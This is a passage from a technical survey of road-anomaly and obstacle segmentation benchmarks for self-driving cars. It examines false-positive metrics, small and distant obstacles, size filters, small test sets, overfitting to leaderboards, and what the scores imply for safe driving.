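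Using 90% recall, as some recent papers do, only changes the recall level at which the false positive rate jumps. The effect is strongest on small sets, where a single obstacle can contain several per cent of the anomalous pixels. Road inpainting has an FPR95 of 98.9% on the 30 public obstacle images and 47.1% on the 327 test images. For the standardised maximum logit, the figures are 91.3% and 36.8%.

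### Counting false regions

A planner reacts to regions more than to single pixels, so the number of false regions better reflects what a passenger would notice. The next table covers the 327 test images of RoadObstacle21 and uses the same loose overlap threshold.

| Method | FPR95 | Obstacles found, of 388 | False regions per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road inpainting | 47.1% | 309 | 1.8 |
| SynBoost | 3.1% | 255 | 1.1 |
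| Maximised entropy | 0.8% | 252 | 0.5 |
| Embedding density | 46.4% | 243 | 33.6 |
| Softmax | 16.6% | 133 | 4.6 |
| Void classifier | 41.5% | 38 | 1.1 |

Road inpainting and embedding density have almost the same FPR95, but embedding density produces 19 times as many false regions and finds fewer obstacles. SynBoost, maximised entropy and embedding density can be compared directly on false regions because each finds roughly 250 obstacles, and maximised entropy clearly produces the fewest. The void classifier produces about as many false regions as SynBoost, but only because it flags so little, and it finds just a tenth of the obstacles.

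These counts come from a much stricter threshold than FPR95 does. The benchmark software builds each mask at the threshold with the best pixel F1, which is 79.6 for maximised entropy. At 95% recall, its precision is 27%, so its F1 would be about 42. Maximised entropy therefore produces few false regions at a threshold where it misses more than a third of the obstacles. Chan and colleagues don't report how many false regions it would produce if it had to find nearly all of them, but the number would probably be much higher.

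The counts also depend on the rule that discards predicted regions smaller than 50 pixels. At an overlap threshold of 0.5, removing the rule raises the number of false regions from 158 to 758 for maximised entropy, from 586 to 4,789 for road inpainting and from 1,503 to 9,624 for softmax. The number of missed obstacles hardly changes, so the rule is sensible. The void classifier's false regions instead fall from 350 to 123. Removing a rule that only deletes regions can't lower the count, so the two runs probably differ in some other respect.

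### Why the count can't be multiplied by a frame rate

Maximised entropy produces 0.46 false regions per image. For several reasons, it is wrong to multiply this figure by the frame rate to estimate how many false regions a car would produce while driving. At 25 images per second, the result would be more than 41,000 per hour, which would be unacceptable.

Consecutive frames show the same road, so a manhole cover that a method flags in 50 frames in a row adds 50 to the false-positive count but would make the car brake unnecessarily only once. Tracking can also remove some of the flags, as it did for Maag and colleagues. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* reports that methods using several frames have significantly fewer false positives by its pixel measures.

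The test images also differ from ordinary driving. About a third show either a cracked road with snow beside it or a wet road reflecting the sun, a far larger share than most drivers see. This pushes the estimate up, but other factors push it down. The benchmark doesn't count false alarms off the road, its threshold is chosen using the test labels, and an hour's drive may include surfaces that none of its scenes contain.

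In their 2016 stereo work, Ramos and colleagues reported 0.5 false boxes per frame on Lost and Found, but one false positive every 2 km in practice. At 50 km/h and 25 frames per second, a car records 3,600 frames over 2 km, so the dataset rate would predict 1,800 false boxes instead of one. Even if their practical figure is ten times too optimistic, the gap is still 180-fold.

### Which roads cause the trouble

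Maximised entropy has an AP of 98.6 on gravel, 64.3 on the motorway and 43.2 on wet road in sunlight, but AP is a poor basis for comparing surfaces because it depends on the share of obstacle pixels. Mean component F1 is better because it avoids this dependence, although the number and size of the obstacles still affect it.

| Surface | Softmax | Road inpainting | SynBoost | Maximised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
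| Wet road reflecting the sun | 4.4 | 22.0 | 25.4 | 30.6 |
| Cracked road, snow beside it | 3.2 | 18.4 | 14.7 | 42.5 |
| Motorway | 0.8 | 78.1 | 48.8 | 35.1 |
| Bricks | 26.8 | 73.7 | 70.3 | 61.0 |
| Grey asphalt | 14.9 | 79.8 | 54.0 | 70.2 |
| Dark asphalt after rain, with leaves | 25.7 | 47.2 | 66.5 | 71.9 |
| Gravel | 21.0 | 74.7 | 54.5 | 88.7 |

Chan and colleagues suggest that cracks and leaves trigger false positives, and that gravel or a wet surface may differ so much from the training images that a method mistakes the road itself for an anomaly. All four methods do badly on wet and cracked roads, which fits this explanation, but gravel is the easiest surface for maximised entropy and fairly easy for road inpainting. Embedding density fails on gravel, with an AP of 2.7, but also on nearly every other surface.

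On the motorway, by contrast, maximised entropy's low F1 may come from missed obstacles rather than false alarms. Road inpainting does very well there, so obstacles can be detected on that surface, and a smooth motorway seems unlikely to cause false alarms. This is a guess, because the benchmark paper gives neither FPR95 nor false-region counts by surface.

A pooled FPR95 can also hide poor results on one surface. The software applies one threshold to all 327 images, and 72 of them show the sunlit wet road. If every image had the same amount of road, an overall FPR95 of 0.8% could mean that the method wrongly flags 3.6% of the wet road and none of the road in the other images.

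### Newer methods

FPR95 has fallen since 2021. The next table converts some of the scores from the two SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks to precision, assuming the test sets' shares of anomalous pixels. VL-Anomaly's scores might come from the small public sets instead, which would make its precisions inaccurate.

| Method | FPR95, RoadAnomaly21 | Precision at 95% recall | FPR95, RoadObstacle21 | Precision at 95% recall |
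|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximised entropy | 15.0% | 52% | 0.8% | 27% |
| Mask2Anomaly | 14.6% | 52% | 0.2% | 59% |
| VL-Anomaly | 3.5% | 82% | 0.6% | 33% |
| UNO | 2.0% | 89% | Not listed | Not listed |
| OoDDINO | Not listed | Not listed | 0.05% | 85% |

If OoDDINO's figure is correct, it is a big improvement, because most of the flagged pixels would belong to real obstacles even with 95% of the obstacle pixels found. About 400 road pixels per image would still be wrongly flagged, and these could form several false regions or just a thin, harmless margin around a real obstacle.

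He and colleagues attribute VL-Anomaly's lower FPR95 mainly to fewer false positives on ordinary background such as sky and vegetation. That can help on RoadAnomaly21, where the background is scored, but on RoadObstacle21 only the road is scored. There, VL-Anomaly's FPR95 is three times Mask2Anomaly's, although its mean PPV is slightly better, at 73.4 against 70.3. So its predicted regions are slightly more precise at its mask threshold, but it produces more false positives when it has to find nearly every anomaly pixel.

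The VL-Anomaly paper doesn't report the number of false regions. Its mean PPV of 73.4% implies that at most about 35% of the predicted regions are false at an overlap threshold of 0.25, but readers can't convert that to a rate per image without the total number of regions. Neither this paper nor the one on the polygon method breaks its scores down by road surface, so their results don't show whether wet and cracked roads remain a weakness.

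The best recent evidence that unfamiliar roads are not the only cause of false alarms comes from *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (Varghese, Hueger and Maag, 2026). The method prompts SAM 2 to segment the road with three points low in the image, two background points near the top and a box around the bottom 70%. SAM 2 returns a logit ℓ for each pixel, and the anomaly score is 1 − σ(ℓ), where the sigmoid function σ maps the logit to a value between 0 and 1. SAM 2 was trained on far more varied images than Cityscapes contains, which should remove most false alarms caused by unfamiliar roads. But the method still flags textured asphalt, lane markings, manhole covers, road edges and even the bonnet of the car carrying the camera.

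They remove many of these with geometry:

1. Widen the road mask by 10 pixels, which absorbs thin false strips along kerbs and guardrails.
2. Group the pixels that score above 0.5 into regions.
3. Estimate the depth of the scene with Depth Anything V2, a network that works from a single picture.
4. Compare the depth of each region with that of a ring of road around it, and drop the region if the difference is too small.

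The depth check is close to the idea behind the 2016 stereo test, since paint and manhole covers lie in the plane of the road and crates don't. Varghese and colleagues claim that the check preserves recall by construction. That is hard to accept, because the rule as they describe it would drop a plank lying flat, which has nearly the same depth as the road around it. They acknowledge that widening the mask can cause small obstacles near the edge of the road to be missed. Reflections may be harder to filter out than manhole covers, because a depth network could place a mirrored tree far below the surface.

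### False regions at a fixed object recall

An alternative to FPR95 is to lower the threshold until a method finds a fixed share of the obstacles, such as 95%, and then count the false regions per image. Every obstacle would count equally, and the result would be easier to understand than a share of road pixels. In 2016, Pinggera and colleagues instead fixed the number of false boxes at three per frame and reported how much of an average object their method covered. The comparison above between SynBoost, maximised entropy and embedding density is roughly the first measure at 65% recall, and it is possible only because the three methods find similar numbers of obstacles.

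Counting false regions per image at 95% recall would have its own problems. With 388 obstacles, 95% recall allows 19 misses, and some methods might never reach it. Lowering the threshold enlarges the flagged regions, and a crate inside a flagged patch of road many times its size fails the overlap test and still counts as missed. If a crate counted as found whenever a region touched it, a method could flag the entire road in every image and find every obstacle with only one false region per image, fewer than road inpainting makes. A benchmark that used this looser rule would therefore also have to limit how much of the road a method may flag.

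Reversing the measure, as Pinggera and colleagues did, is probably more practical. Organisers would set a limit on false alarms, such as one false region per ten images, and report the share of obstacles found. That share can be calculated for any method that can meet the limit. Organisers could also report it separately for each surface, so that a good result on gravel would not offset a bad one on a wet road.

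## Small and distant obstacles

The obstacles that methods miss tend to look small in the image, either because they are small objects or because they are far away. A car needs to notice distant obstacles early enough to stop or steer round them.

### From centimetres to pixels

The height of an object in the image, in pixels, is

h = f × H / Z

where H is its real height, Z its distance and f the focal length in pixels. The next table uses the Lost and Found camera's focal length of 2,300 pixels. Its last column is the distance beyond which the front of a cube covers fewer than 50 pixels, a limit that matters for SegmentMeIfYouCan.

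| Height of the object | Pixels at 20 m | Pixels at 50 m | Pixels at 100 m | Cube's front falls below 50 pixels at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 5.8 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 16 m |
| 15 cm | 17.3 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 49 m |
| 30 cm | 34.5 | 13.8 | 6.9 | 98 m |

Doubling an obstacle's distance halves its height in the image and divides its area by four. The front of a 5 cm cube covers about 33 pixels at 20 m and 5 at 50 m.

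Ramos and colleagues measured every object in the Lost and Found dataset, and 97% are less than 60 pixels tall in the image. Their stereo test detects more than 90% of the objects taller than 20 pixels. A 30 cm box reaches 20 pixels at about 35 m, and a 5 cm block only when the car is less than 6 m away.

### Scores on a coarse grid

Most segmentation networks shrink the image to a grid whose cells are often 8 or 16 pixels wide, then enlarge the result at the end. Embedding density, for example, scores a coarse grid and interpolates to get a score for each pixel. With the Lost and Found camera, a 16-pixel cell covers a width of 35 cm at a distance of 50 m, and the front of a 5 cm cube fills about 2% of it.

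Enlarging the grid also blurs the outline. Suppose a network gives a score of 1 to the cell containing a 5 cm cube 20 m away and 0 to every other cell. After interpolation, a score threshold of 0.5 flags a spot of about 157 pixels, of which the cube fills at most 33. The cube's sIoU and the spot's PPV are therefore at most 21%. Although the network picked the right cell, the SegmentMeIfYouCan rules count the cube as missed and the spot as a false region, even at the loosest matching threshold.

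On RoadObstacle21, embedding density finds 243 of the 388 obstacles at an overlap threshold of 0.25 but only 18 at 0.75, while maximised entropy finds 252 and 141. The grid can explain only part of embedding density's drop, because the method also flags a lot of harmless road.

Shrinking the input image causes similar problems. When Pinggera and colleagues halved the image size to speed up processing, their stereo method covered less of the average object, which they attributed mainly to the smallest objects at long distances.

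A network with a coarse grid can still detect small obstacles. The network that Ramos and colleagues trained found two 5 cm obstacles 42 m away, each less than 3 pixels tall, that the stereo test missed. It has extra connections that carry finer detail from its early layers to the output. It had also trained on Lost and Found, so it had seen small obstacles on similar roads.

DINOv2 also works on coarse patches. Shoeb and colleagues attached a feature pyramid decoder, which combines information at several resolutions, to a DINOv2 encoder and trained it to maximise entropy. On the filtered version of Lost and Found, its AP is almost the same as that of PixOOD, which also uses DINOv2 (85.4 against 85.1), but its mean sIoU is much higher (57.4 against 30.2). Outlier training and the choice of mask threshold may explain some of the difference, but coarse patches alone don't prevent good coverage.

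### Results by region size

Chan and colleagues sorted the ground-truth regions in each SegmentMeIfYouCan test set by size and split them into eight groups. On RoadObstacle21, where obstacles range from 18 to 77,435 pixels, the group with the smallest obstacles has 66 and the other seven have 46 each. On RoadAnomaly21, the group with the smallest anomalies has 35 and the others have 32 each.

In both sets, mean sIoU rises with region size. On RoadObstacle21, methods built for the task, such as maximised entropy and SynBoost, do much better than the rest. Chan and colleagues also counted the regions in which a method flags no pixel. This test is much more lenient than the usual overlap thresholds, but the methods still miss many of the smallest regions completely.

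One likely reason is that the default mask threshold maximises pixel F1, and small obstacles contribute very little to that score. RoadObstacle21 contains roughly 814,000 obstacle pixels, and its largest obstacle makes up nearly a tenth of them. Fifty obstacles of 50 pixels each would make up 0.3%, so missing all fifty would hardly change the best threshold.

FPR95 is just as insensitive to small obstacles. At 95% recall, a method may miss about 40,700 obstacle pixels on this set, so it could completely miss 200 obstacles of 200 pixels each.

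### The minimum-size filter

Chan and colleagues write that they based the default size limits for predicted regions on the smallest true regions. The limits are 50 pixels on the obstacle track and 500 on the anomaly track, but the smallest true regions have only 18 and 122 pixels.

A mask that fits the 18-pixel obstacle exactly is therefore removed. A 50-pixel mask is kept, but at most 18 of its pixels can be correct, so its PPV and the obstacle's sIoU are at most 36%. The obstacle can therefore count as found at only the three loosest of the eleven overlap thresholds. On the anomaly track, the same limit for the smallest region is 122/500, or 24.4%, just under the loosest threshold. With default masks, no method can find this region unless the same mask also covers a neighbouring anomaly. An obstacle needs at least 38 pixels, and an anomaly at least 376, to be able to pass all eleven thresholds.

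The next table compares results with and without the filter at an overlap threshold of 0.5. Fishyscapes Lost & Found uses the 500-pixel limit, and the other two sets use the 50-pixel limit.

| Test set (true regions) | Method | Missed, with filter | Missed, without | False regions, with filter | False regions, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle21 (388) | Maximised entropy | 177 | 177 | 158 | 758 |
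| RoadObstacle21 (388) | SynBoost | 185 | 185 | 363 | 1,432 |
| Lost and Found NoKnown (1,709) | Maximised entropy | 781 | 778 | 598 | 2,813 |
| Lost and Found NoKnown (1,709) | SynBoost | 930 | 931 | 230 | 535 |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found, validation (165) | Maximised entropy | 121 | 113 | 56 | 1,160 |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found, validation (165) | SynBoost | 107 | 97 | 62 | 723 |

The 50-pixel limit costs these methods almost no true detections, and removing it lowers maximised entropy's mean component F1 on RoadObstacle21 from 54.2 to 30.3. The 500-pixel limit is more harmful. On Fishyscapes Lost & Found it deletes 10 of the 68 obstacles that SynBoost would otherwise find. With that camera, the front of a 30 cm cube falls below 500 pixels at about 31 m. (The same comparison for RoadAnomaly21 is puzzling, because the counts barely change for any method except the ensemble. The filter may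 still have been on for the others.)

Shoeb and colleagues argue that the 50-pixel filter undermines the main advantage of segmentation, its ability to mark small objects, and leaves scattered false alarms unpenalised. The table supports the second point, since the filter hides 600 false regions for maximised entropy on RoadObstacle21. It gives little support to the first, but only because these 2021 methods produced few accurate masks on tiny obstacles. A newer method with sharper masks could lose more from filtering, but the survey has no unfiltered scores to test this.

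Some filter is probably necessary. In the stereo work, Ramos and colleagues found that proposed boxes less than about 10 cm high were more typical of false alarms than of real obstacles. But a fixed minimum number of pixels is a crude rule, because the farther away an object is, the larger it must be to pass. Pinggera and colleagues had avoided this problem in 2016 by requiring fewer points in a distant cluster than in a near one. Software for single photographs would need an estimate of depth to do the same.

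### Bricks and stones on Indian roads

The hardest dataset of small obstacles comes from Hyderabad. *LiDAR guided Small obstacle Segmentation* (Singh, Kamireddypalli and colleagues, 2020) presents 15 sequences recorded with a camera and a cheap 16-beam lidar, with 2,927 labelled images. It counts an obstacle as small if its longest side is shorter than the diameter of a car wheel, about 53 cm. The obstacles include stones, bricks, plastic and sleeping dogs.

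Chan and colleagues ran eight camera methods on the test images. They count 491 images with 1,203 obstacles, whereas Singh and colleagues list 460 images. The average obstacle covers 0.03% of the image, less than a third of the average on RoadObstacle21.

All eight methods do very badly. SynBoost, the best of them, has an AP of 12.5. At the loosest overlap threshold, it misses 1,009 obstacles according to the results table, or 1,100 according to the text. The table's figure is probably right, because it reproduces the published F1 of 14.9. By that count, SynBoost finds 194 obstacles, or 16%, and produces about six false regions for each one it finds. Maximised entropy finds only 44. Road inpainting, which did best on SegmentMeIfYouCan's night images, was not among the eight.

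Chan and colleagues blame the images, which they describe as purposely challenging because of low light, blur and barely visible obstacles. They conclude that the dataset is unsuitable for camera-only methods. Singh and colleagues chose the test sequences for their difficulty, but the difficulties they mention are turns, occlusions and shadows.

The paper's experiments help separate the limits of the images from those of the methods. It fine-tunes two ordinary segmentation networks on the dataset, first with images alone and then with hints from the lidar. The hints mark places where the distance along one sweep of a beam jumps, as at the edge of an object. Neighbouring beams are 2° apart, which puts them about 1.7 m apart at a distance of 50 m, so a single scan often misses a brick. The last version therefore adds hints from the four previous frames.

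| Input | Obstacles detected, DeepLabV3+ | Obstacles detected, HRNet | False share of predictions, DeepLabV3+ | False share of predictions, HRNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 39% | 44% | 28% | 25% |
| Image and current lidar scan | 50% | 47% | 26% | 25% |
| Image and lidar, with earlier frames | 60% | 63% | 18% | 21% |

Using images alone, these networks detect more than twice as many obstacles as SynBoost, so the images contain information that the anomaly methods didn't use. The comparison favors the fine-tuned networks because they were trained on the same kinds of obstacle filmed with the same camera, SynBoost wasn't trained on Indian roads, and a detection needs only 20% overlap.

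The images also limit detection, since even networks trained for the task miss more than half of the obstacles without lidar. A better network or a sharper input might find some of the missed obstacles. But Chan and colleagues are right that a low score on this set is weak evidence about a method's ability to recognise unknown objects. The score is still relevant to a car that relies on cameras and has to drive in poor light.

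Singh and colleagues also claim to detect 73% of small obstacles within 50 m. Their results tables don't include that figure or any breakdown by distance. The 73% may apply only to the nearer obstacles, while the 60% and 63% cover all of them.

### Newer results and missing distances

Newer papers still rarely report results by size, though *OoDIS* does so for its instance scores. Nekrasov and colleagues report lower lidar scores for small objects and for distant ones. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* finds that very small obstacles are frequent in all the datasets it compares.

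Mean sIoU is a rough substitute for a size breakdown because it weights every obstacle equally. The next table gives the values that Shoeb and colleagues list for methods with results on both of their test sets. LR builds its anomaly scores on features and masks from SAM.

| Method | Mean sIoU, RoadObstacle21 | Mean sIoU, Lost and Found NoKnown |
|---|---|---|
| Maximised entropy | 47.9 | 45.9 |
| PixOOD | 42.7 | 30.2 |
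| RbA, with outlier training | 53.3 | 45.6 |
| UEM | 57.9 | 39.5 |
| LR | 62.9 | 49.7 |

Three of the four newer methods cover the average RoadObstacle21 obstacle better than maximised entropy does, but only LR does so on Lost and Found. This is surprising because Lost and Found has the more familiar roads. Its obstacles are slightly smaller on average, at 0.08% of the image against 0.10%, but that difference seems too small to fully explain the result. LR also has an FPR95 of 100% on Lost and Found, so some obstacle pixels must get the lowest possible score. Shoeb and colleagues note that SAM assigns no mask to an object that no prompt hits, which could be the cause.

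An obstacle's size in pixels is a poor measure of its distance. A 100-pixel region could be a brick nearby or a crate much farther off, and the car has far less time to react to the brick. RoadAnomaly21 can't distinguish these cases because its web photographs come from many unknown cameras. For RoadObstacle21, Chan and colleagues chose frames at certain distances "at a rough guess", and they group results by size in pixels alone. Street Obstacle Sequences and CARLA-WildLife record the distance to each obstacle, but few papers on single images use them.

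Lost and Found would be easier to use for this purpose. Ramos and colleagues calculated the distance to every labelled object from the stereo images and found that most are between 10 and 70 m away, with a maximum of 110 m in the test set. The stereo pairs are public, so other researchers could repeat the calculation and report how many obstacles a method finds at each distance.

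## Small test sets, reuse and overfitting

The test sets are small, and splitting the obstacles by size or distance leaves only a few dozen in each group, so luck can account for part of a method's score. Researchers have also used the same images for years, giving them many chances to fit their methods to the test sets.

### How many independent objects there are

The next table uses counts from Chan and colleagues.

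| Test set | Images | Regions | Scenes | Types of object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 | 262 | 100 | 26 |
| RoadObstacle21 | 327 | 388 | 8 | 31 |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found, validation | 100 | 165 | 12 | 7 |
| Lost and Found NoKnown | 1,043 | 1,709 | 12 | 7 |

At an overlap threshold of 0.5, maximised entropy finds 147 of the 262 regions in RoadAnomaly21, or 56%. If the regions were independent draws from all the anomalies a camera might meet, the standard error would be

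√(0.56 × 0.44 / 262) = 3.1 points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, so the true share would probably lie between 50% and 62%.

The 262 regions aren't independent, because they share 100 images. If a method misses one sheep in a dark photograph, it will probably miss the next sheep too. With m regions per image (2.6 here) and a correlation r between the outcomes within an image, the interval widens by a factor of about √(1 + (m − 1) × r). If r were 0.3, for illustration, the interval would be 7 points either way. If the method always found or missed all the regions in an image together, it would be 10 points either way.

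RoadObstacle21 has more regions but far fewer scenes. Maximised entropy detects 211 of its 388 obstacles, or 54%, and the same calculation gives an interval of 5 points either way. That interval applies to new obstacles on the same roads. For new roads, the sample size is the number of road surfaces, which Chan and colleagues give as eight in one table and seven in another. Across the seven, maximised entropy's mean component F1 ranges from 30.6 on the sunlit wet road to 88.7 on gravel and averages 57, with an interval of 20 points either way.

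Its lead over SynBoost is uncertain for the same reason. The lead averages 9 points of component F1 across the seven surfaces, with an interval from −7 to 26. The organisers chose the surfaces for variety, so the spread may be wider than on ordinary roads, but seven surfaces are too few to establish that either method would do better on a new one.

The 1,709 regions in Lost and Found NoKnown come from 12 scenes, about 142 per scene, and many are the same crate in successive frames. If the regions were independent, the interval would be only 2.4 points either way, which would make this the most reliable set. But even a correlation of 0.05 within scenes would leave the equivalent of about 210 independent regions, fewer than RoadAnomaly21 has.

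### Pixel scores depend on even fewer objects

Because AP and FPR95 count pixels, a few big objects determine much of the score. If region sizes have mean μ and standard deviation σ, then n regions provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (σ/μ)²)

regions of equal size. In RoadAnomaly21 the average region covers 4.12% of the image, with a standard deviation of 7.29%, so the 262 regions count like about 63. The same formula gives roughly 50 for RoadObstacle21 and 40 for the Fishyscapes validation set.

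The largest object in RoadAnomaly21 covers 883,319 pixels. The whole set has between 13 and 29 million anomalous pixels, depending on how many images are 1,280 by 720 pixels and how many are 2,048 by 1,024, so this object accounts for 3% to 7% of them. An otherwise strong method that gave it lower anomaly scores than the road would lose roughly 2 to 6 points of AP.

By comparison, the best recent methods are very close. LARAD leads UNO by 0.3 points of AP on this set, and RbA, which had the fifth-highest score in the earlier comparisons, is only 2.1 points behind LARAD. VL-Anomaly and Mask2Anomaly differ by 0.1 in component F1. The gaps were much larger in 2021, when maximised entropy found 56% of the regions at the 0.5 threshold and image resynthesis found 42%. That difference is too large to attribute to the sample.

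### Comparing two methods on the same images

The confidence interval around a single score overstates the uncertainty about which of two methods is better, because both are tested on the same images and often fail on the same objects. The comparison depends on the regions that only one of them finds.

Suppose method A finds 147 of the 262 regions and method B finds 155. The published totals alone don't show how strong the evidence for B is, because that depends on which regions each method finds. If B finds everything that A finds and eight more, the evidence is strong, since two equally good methods would split those eight regions as unevenly as 8 to 0 less than 1% of the time. If B finds 20 regions that A misses and A finds 12 that B misses, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five.

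If two methods disagree on a tenth of the regions in RoadAnomaly21, the shares of regions they find must differ by at least about 4 percentage points for the gap to clearly exceed chance. Detecting a 1-point gap would take about 3,800 independent regions.

Scores also vary between training runs. SynBoost's AP had a standard deviation of 5 points across runs, so two runs would differ by more than 7 points about a third of the time. In LARAD's ablations on RoadAnomaly's 60 images, each component of the network accounted for 0.8 to 2.7 points. A newer method may vary less than SynBoost, but without repeated runs it is hard to know whether gains of that size are real.

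### From the public images to the hidden ones

SegmentMeIfYouCan shows directly how much scores vary between samples, because Chan and colleagues ran the same methods on the small public sets and the hidden test sets. The AP values are below.

| Method | Anomaly track, 10 public images | Anomaly track, 100 hidden | Obstacle track, 30 public images | Obstacle track, 327 hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
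| Maximised entropy | 80.7 | 85.5 | 94.4 | 85.1 |
| SynBoost | 68.8 | 56.4 | 81.4 | 70.3 |
| Image resynthesis | 76.4 | 52.3 | 70.3 | 37.2 |
| Road inpainting | Not run | Not run | 90.4 | 52.6 |
| Softmax | 40.4 | 28.0 | 43.4 | 15.7 |
| Dropout | 29.2 | 28.9 | 7.9 | 3.7 |

All eleven methods scored lower on the hidden obstacle images than on the public ones, and eight of ten scored lower on the hidden anomaly images. Overfitting is probably not the cause, because plain softmax has nothing to tune and still fell from 43.4 to 15.7 on the obstacle track. The public images are easier, perhaps partly because obstacles take up more of each image.

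The order of the methods changed much less than their scores. Maximised entropy is first in every column, and most of the others stay within a place or two, but the gaps between methods are less stable. On the ten public images, image resynthesis is only 4 points behind maximised entropy, so a developer might reasonably have preferred it because it needs no outlier images. On the hidden images, it is 33 points behind.

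Those ten images contain only 16 regions, and maximised entropy finds 13 of them (81%). The 95% interval for that rate is about 54% to 96%, which barely includes the 56% it finds on the hidden images. Its component F1 also fell there, from 41.6 to 34.5, while its AP rose.

Some papers nevertheless use the ten images to show progress. *supplementary MOoSe*, the supplement for a 2022 method, reports that MOoSe raises the AP of the softmax score on these images from 54.8 to 60.4. The 54.8 baseline is 14 points higher than the softmax result Chan and colleagues got on the same images, so the choice of network changed the score more than the method did.

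### How the answers reach the methods

The simplest way to overfit to the test set is to use public labels. EPFL offers the original RoadAnomaly labels for download, which affects up to 32 of the 100 hidden test images. The organisers could check whether this matters by scoring the 68 new images separately. A method that benefited from the old labels would do unusually well on the other 32 images, compared with methods that predate the labels' release.

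Developers can also tune a method to the test set without training on its labels. Suppose someone tries ten settings, each of which would find 56% of regions in the long run, and keeps the one that does best on the 16 public regions. If the ten results were independent, the chosen setting would find about 75% of them on average. Settings of the same method find mostly the same regions, so the actual overestimate is smaller, but it could easily exceed the improvement the developer hoped to measure. Chan and colleagues advise against fine-tuning on the public sets, but Hölle and colleagues used the ten images to choose between layers of DINOv2.

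Repeated submissions have the same effect on the hidden images. With 262 regions, the best of ten equally good and independent entries would look about 5 points better than it is. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may design methods that overfit the benchmark even though the labels are secret. A public leaderboard adds to this risk because researchers can see which ideas scored well on these 100 images and build on those ideas.

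Lidar research has a related problem with splits. For ReinSeg, Zhang and colleagues selected models on every fifth scan of two ordinary drives and trained on the rest. The lidar sweeps ten times a second, so a selection scan shows almost the same street as the training scans on either side of it. The split therefore doesn't measure how well a model segments the known classes on a new street, although the anomaly scores come from other sequences.

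### A threshold and a filter chosen from the test labels

The SegmentMeIfYouCan software itself uses the answers, since it sets its default mask threshold from the hidden labels.

Chan and colleagues varied the threshold to check how much the choice matters. For most methods, the default gives close to the best possible component F1. The largest shortfalls they mention are 2.8 points for maximised entropy on RoadAnomaly21 and 4.1 points for softmax on RoadObstacle21. The default is therefore fair for comparing methods, but its scores are a poor estimate of what any of them would achieve with a threshold fixed in advance. It also puts entrants who submit their own masks at a disadvantage, because they have to set a threshold without the labels.

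The size filter, which also depends on the labels, has a bigger effect on the ranking. The table shows the mean component F1 of the three best methods with and without the 50-pixel limit.

| Method | RoadObstacle21, with filter | RoadObstacle21, without | Lost and Found NoKnown, with filter | Lost and Found NoKnown, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximised entropy | 54.2 | 30.3 | 55.0 | 32.7 |
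| SynBoost | 40.4 | 19.2 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Road inpainting | 40.2 | 9.3 | 56.9 | 25.2 |

On Lost and Found, removing the filter reverses the order of the three methods. Road inpainting drops from first to last because it produces thousands of tiny false regions, while SynBoost, which produces few, rises from last to first. On RoadObstacle21, the two are practically tied with the filter, but without it SynBoost scores twice as high. A ranking that depends on one constant is weak evidence about which method is better, although the filtered scores aren't unrealistic, since a carmaker might well choose a similar filter without seeing any labels.

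### Submission rules

Of the benchmarks, Fishyscapes has the strictest safeguards against these problems on paper, and it runs the entrants' programs itself. Blum and colleagues let developers tune parameters on the public images but not train on them. The few objects pasted into the public Static images don't appear in the hidden ones, so developers can't learn the test objects from them. The team designed the refreshed FS Web set as a further defence.

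| Benchmark | What entrants send | Rules on tuning or size | Latest evidence of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes | A program | Public images for tuning only | FS Web edition of October 2020 |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan | Anomaly scores or masks | Advice not to fine-tune on public images | A December 2025 paper describing the leaderboard as the only way to get a test score |
| *OoDIS* | A zip file of predictions | Minimum object size of 10 pixels | Open in December 2024, with no end date |

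WildDash, a benchmark for ordinary segmentation in difficult driving scenes, limits each entrant to three submissions in total, which they can't edit after acceptance, and asks them to submit an algorithm only once they have finished developing it. Chan and colleagues describe no such limit in their paper. A limit would stop one team from trying ten settings on the hidden images, though the research field as a whole could still learn from the leaderboard.

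The *OoDIS* competition runs on CodaLab, a public server for such contests. Its object detection track had only three entries in December 2024, with scores of 36.2, 11.1 and 1.2. The lower two match the published results for UGainS and Mask2Anomaly, so only one entry was new. So few entries left little chance to overfit through submissions. However, *OoDIS* reuses older test images, so a method can already be adapted to them before it is submitted. The size rule on the page *Submit Your Method* is less severe than the older filters, since even the smallest labelled region in RoadObstacle21 has 18 pixels.

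Because the labels are secret, entrants can't work out which regions their method missed or test whether its lead over another method could be due to chance. Only the organisers can do this. They could resample the 100 images and publish a confidence interval for each score and for each difference between neighbouring entries in the ranking, which would reveal almost nothing about the labels.

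## What the scores can say about safe driving

A high benchmark score does not by itself show that a car using the method would avoid unexpected objects. The method would also have to do about as well on other images as on the test images, including images taken in rain or at night. The test images would have to resemble what a car meets on the road, and the mask would have to reach the rest of the car's software early enough for the car to stop or steer away.

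### Rankings on four sets of real photographs

Chan and colleagues ran ten methods on all four sets in the next table, which ranks the methods by AP. The table omits road inpainting because they ran it only on the two road-only sets.

| Method | RoadAnomaly21 | Fishyscapes Lost & Found, validation | RoadObstacle21 | Lost and Found NoKnown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximised entropy | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
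| SynBoost | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Image resynthesis | 3 | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Embedding density | 4 | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| Void classifier | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| ODIN | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Dropout | 7 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Softmax | 8 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 9 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Ensemble | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

Maximised entropy and SynBoost take the first two places on every set, and the ensemble is always last or next to last. The order of the top two depends on the set. SynBoost scores 64.9 against 44.3 for maximised entropy on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, but 56.4 against 85.5 on RoadAnomaly21.

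The ranking is much less stable below the top two methods. Image resynthesis and the Mahalanobis distance swap third and ninth place between RoadAnomaly21 and Fishyscapes Lost & Found. The eight methods below the top two have a rank correlation of −0.07 between these sets, where 1 means the rankings agree completely and about 0 means they are unrelated. Among these eight, a method's place on one set therefore does not predict its place on the other.

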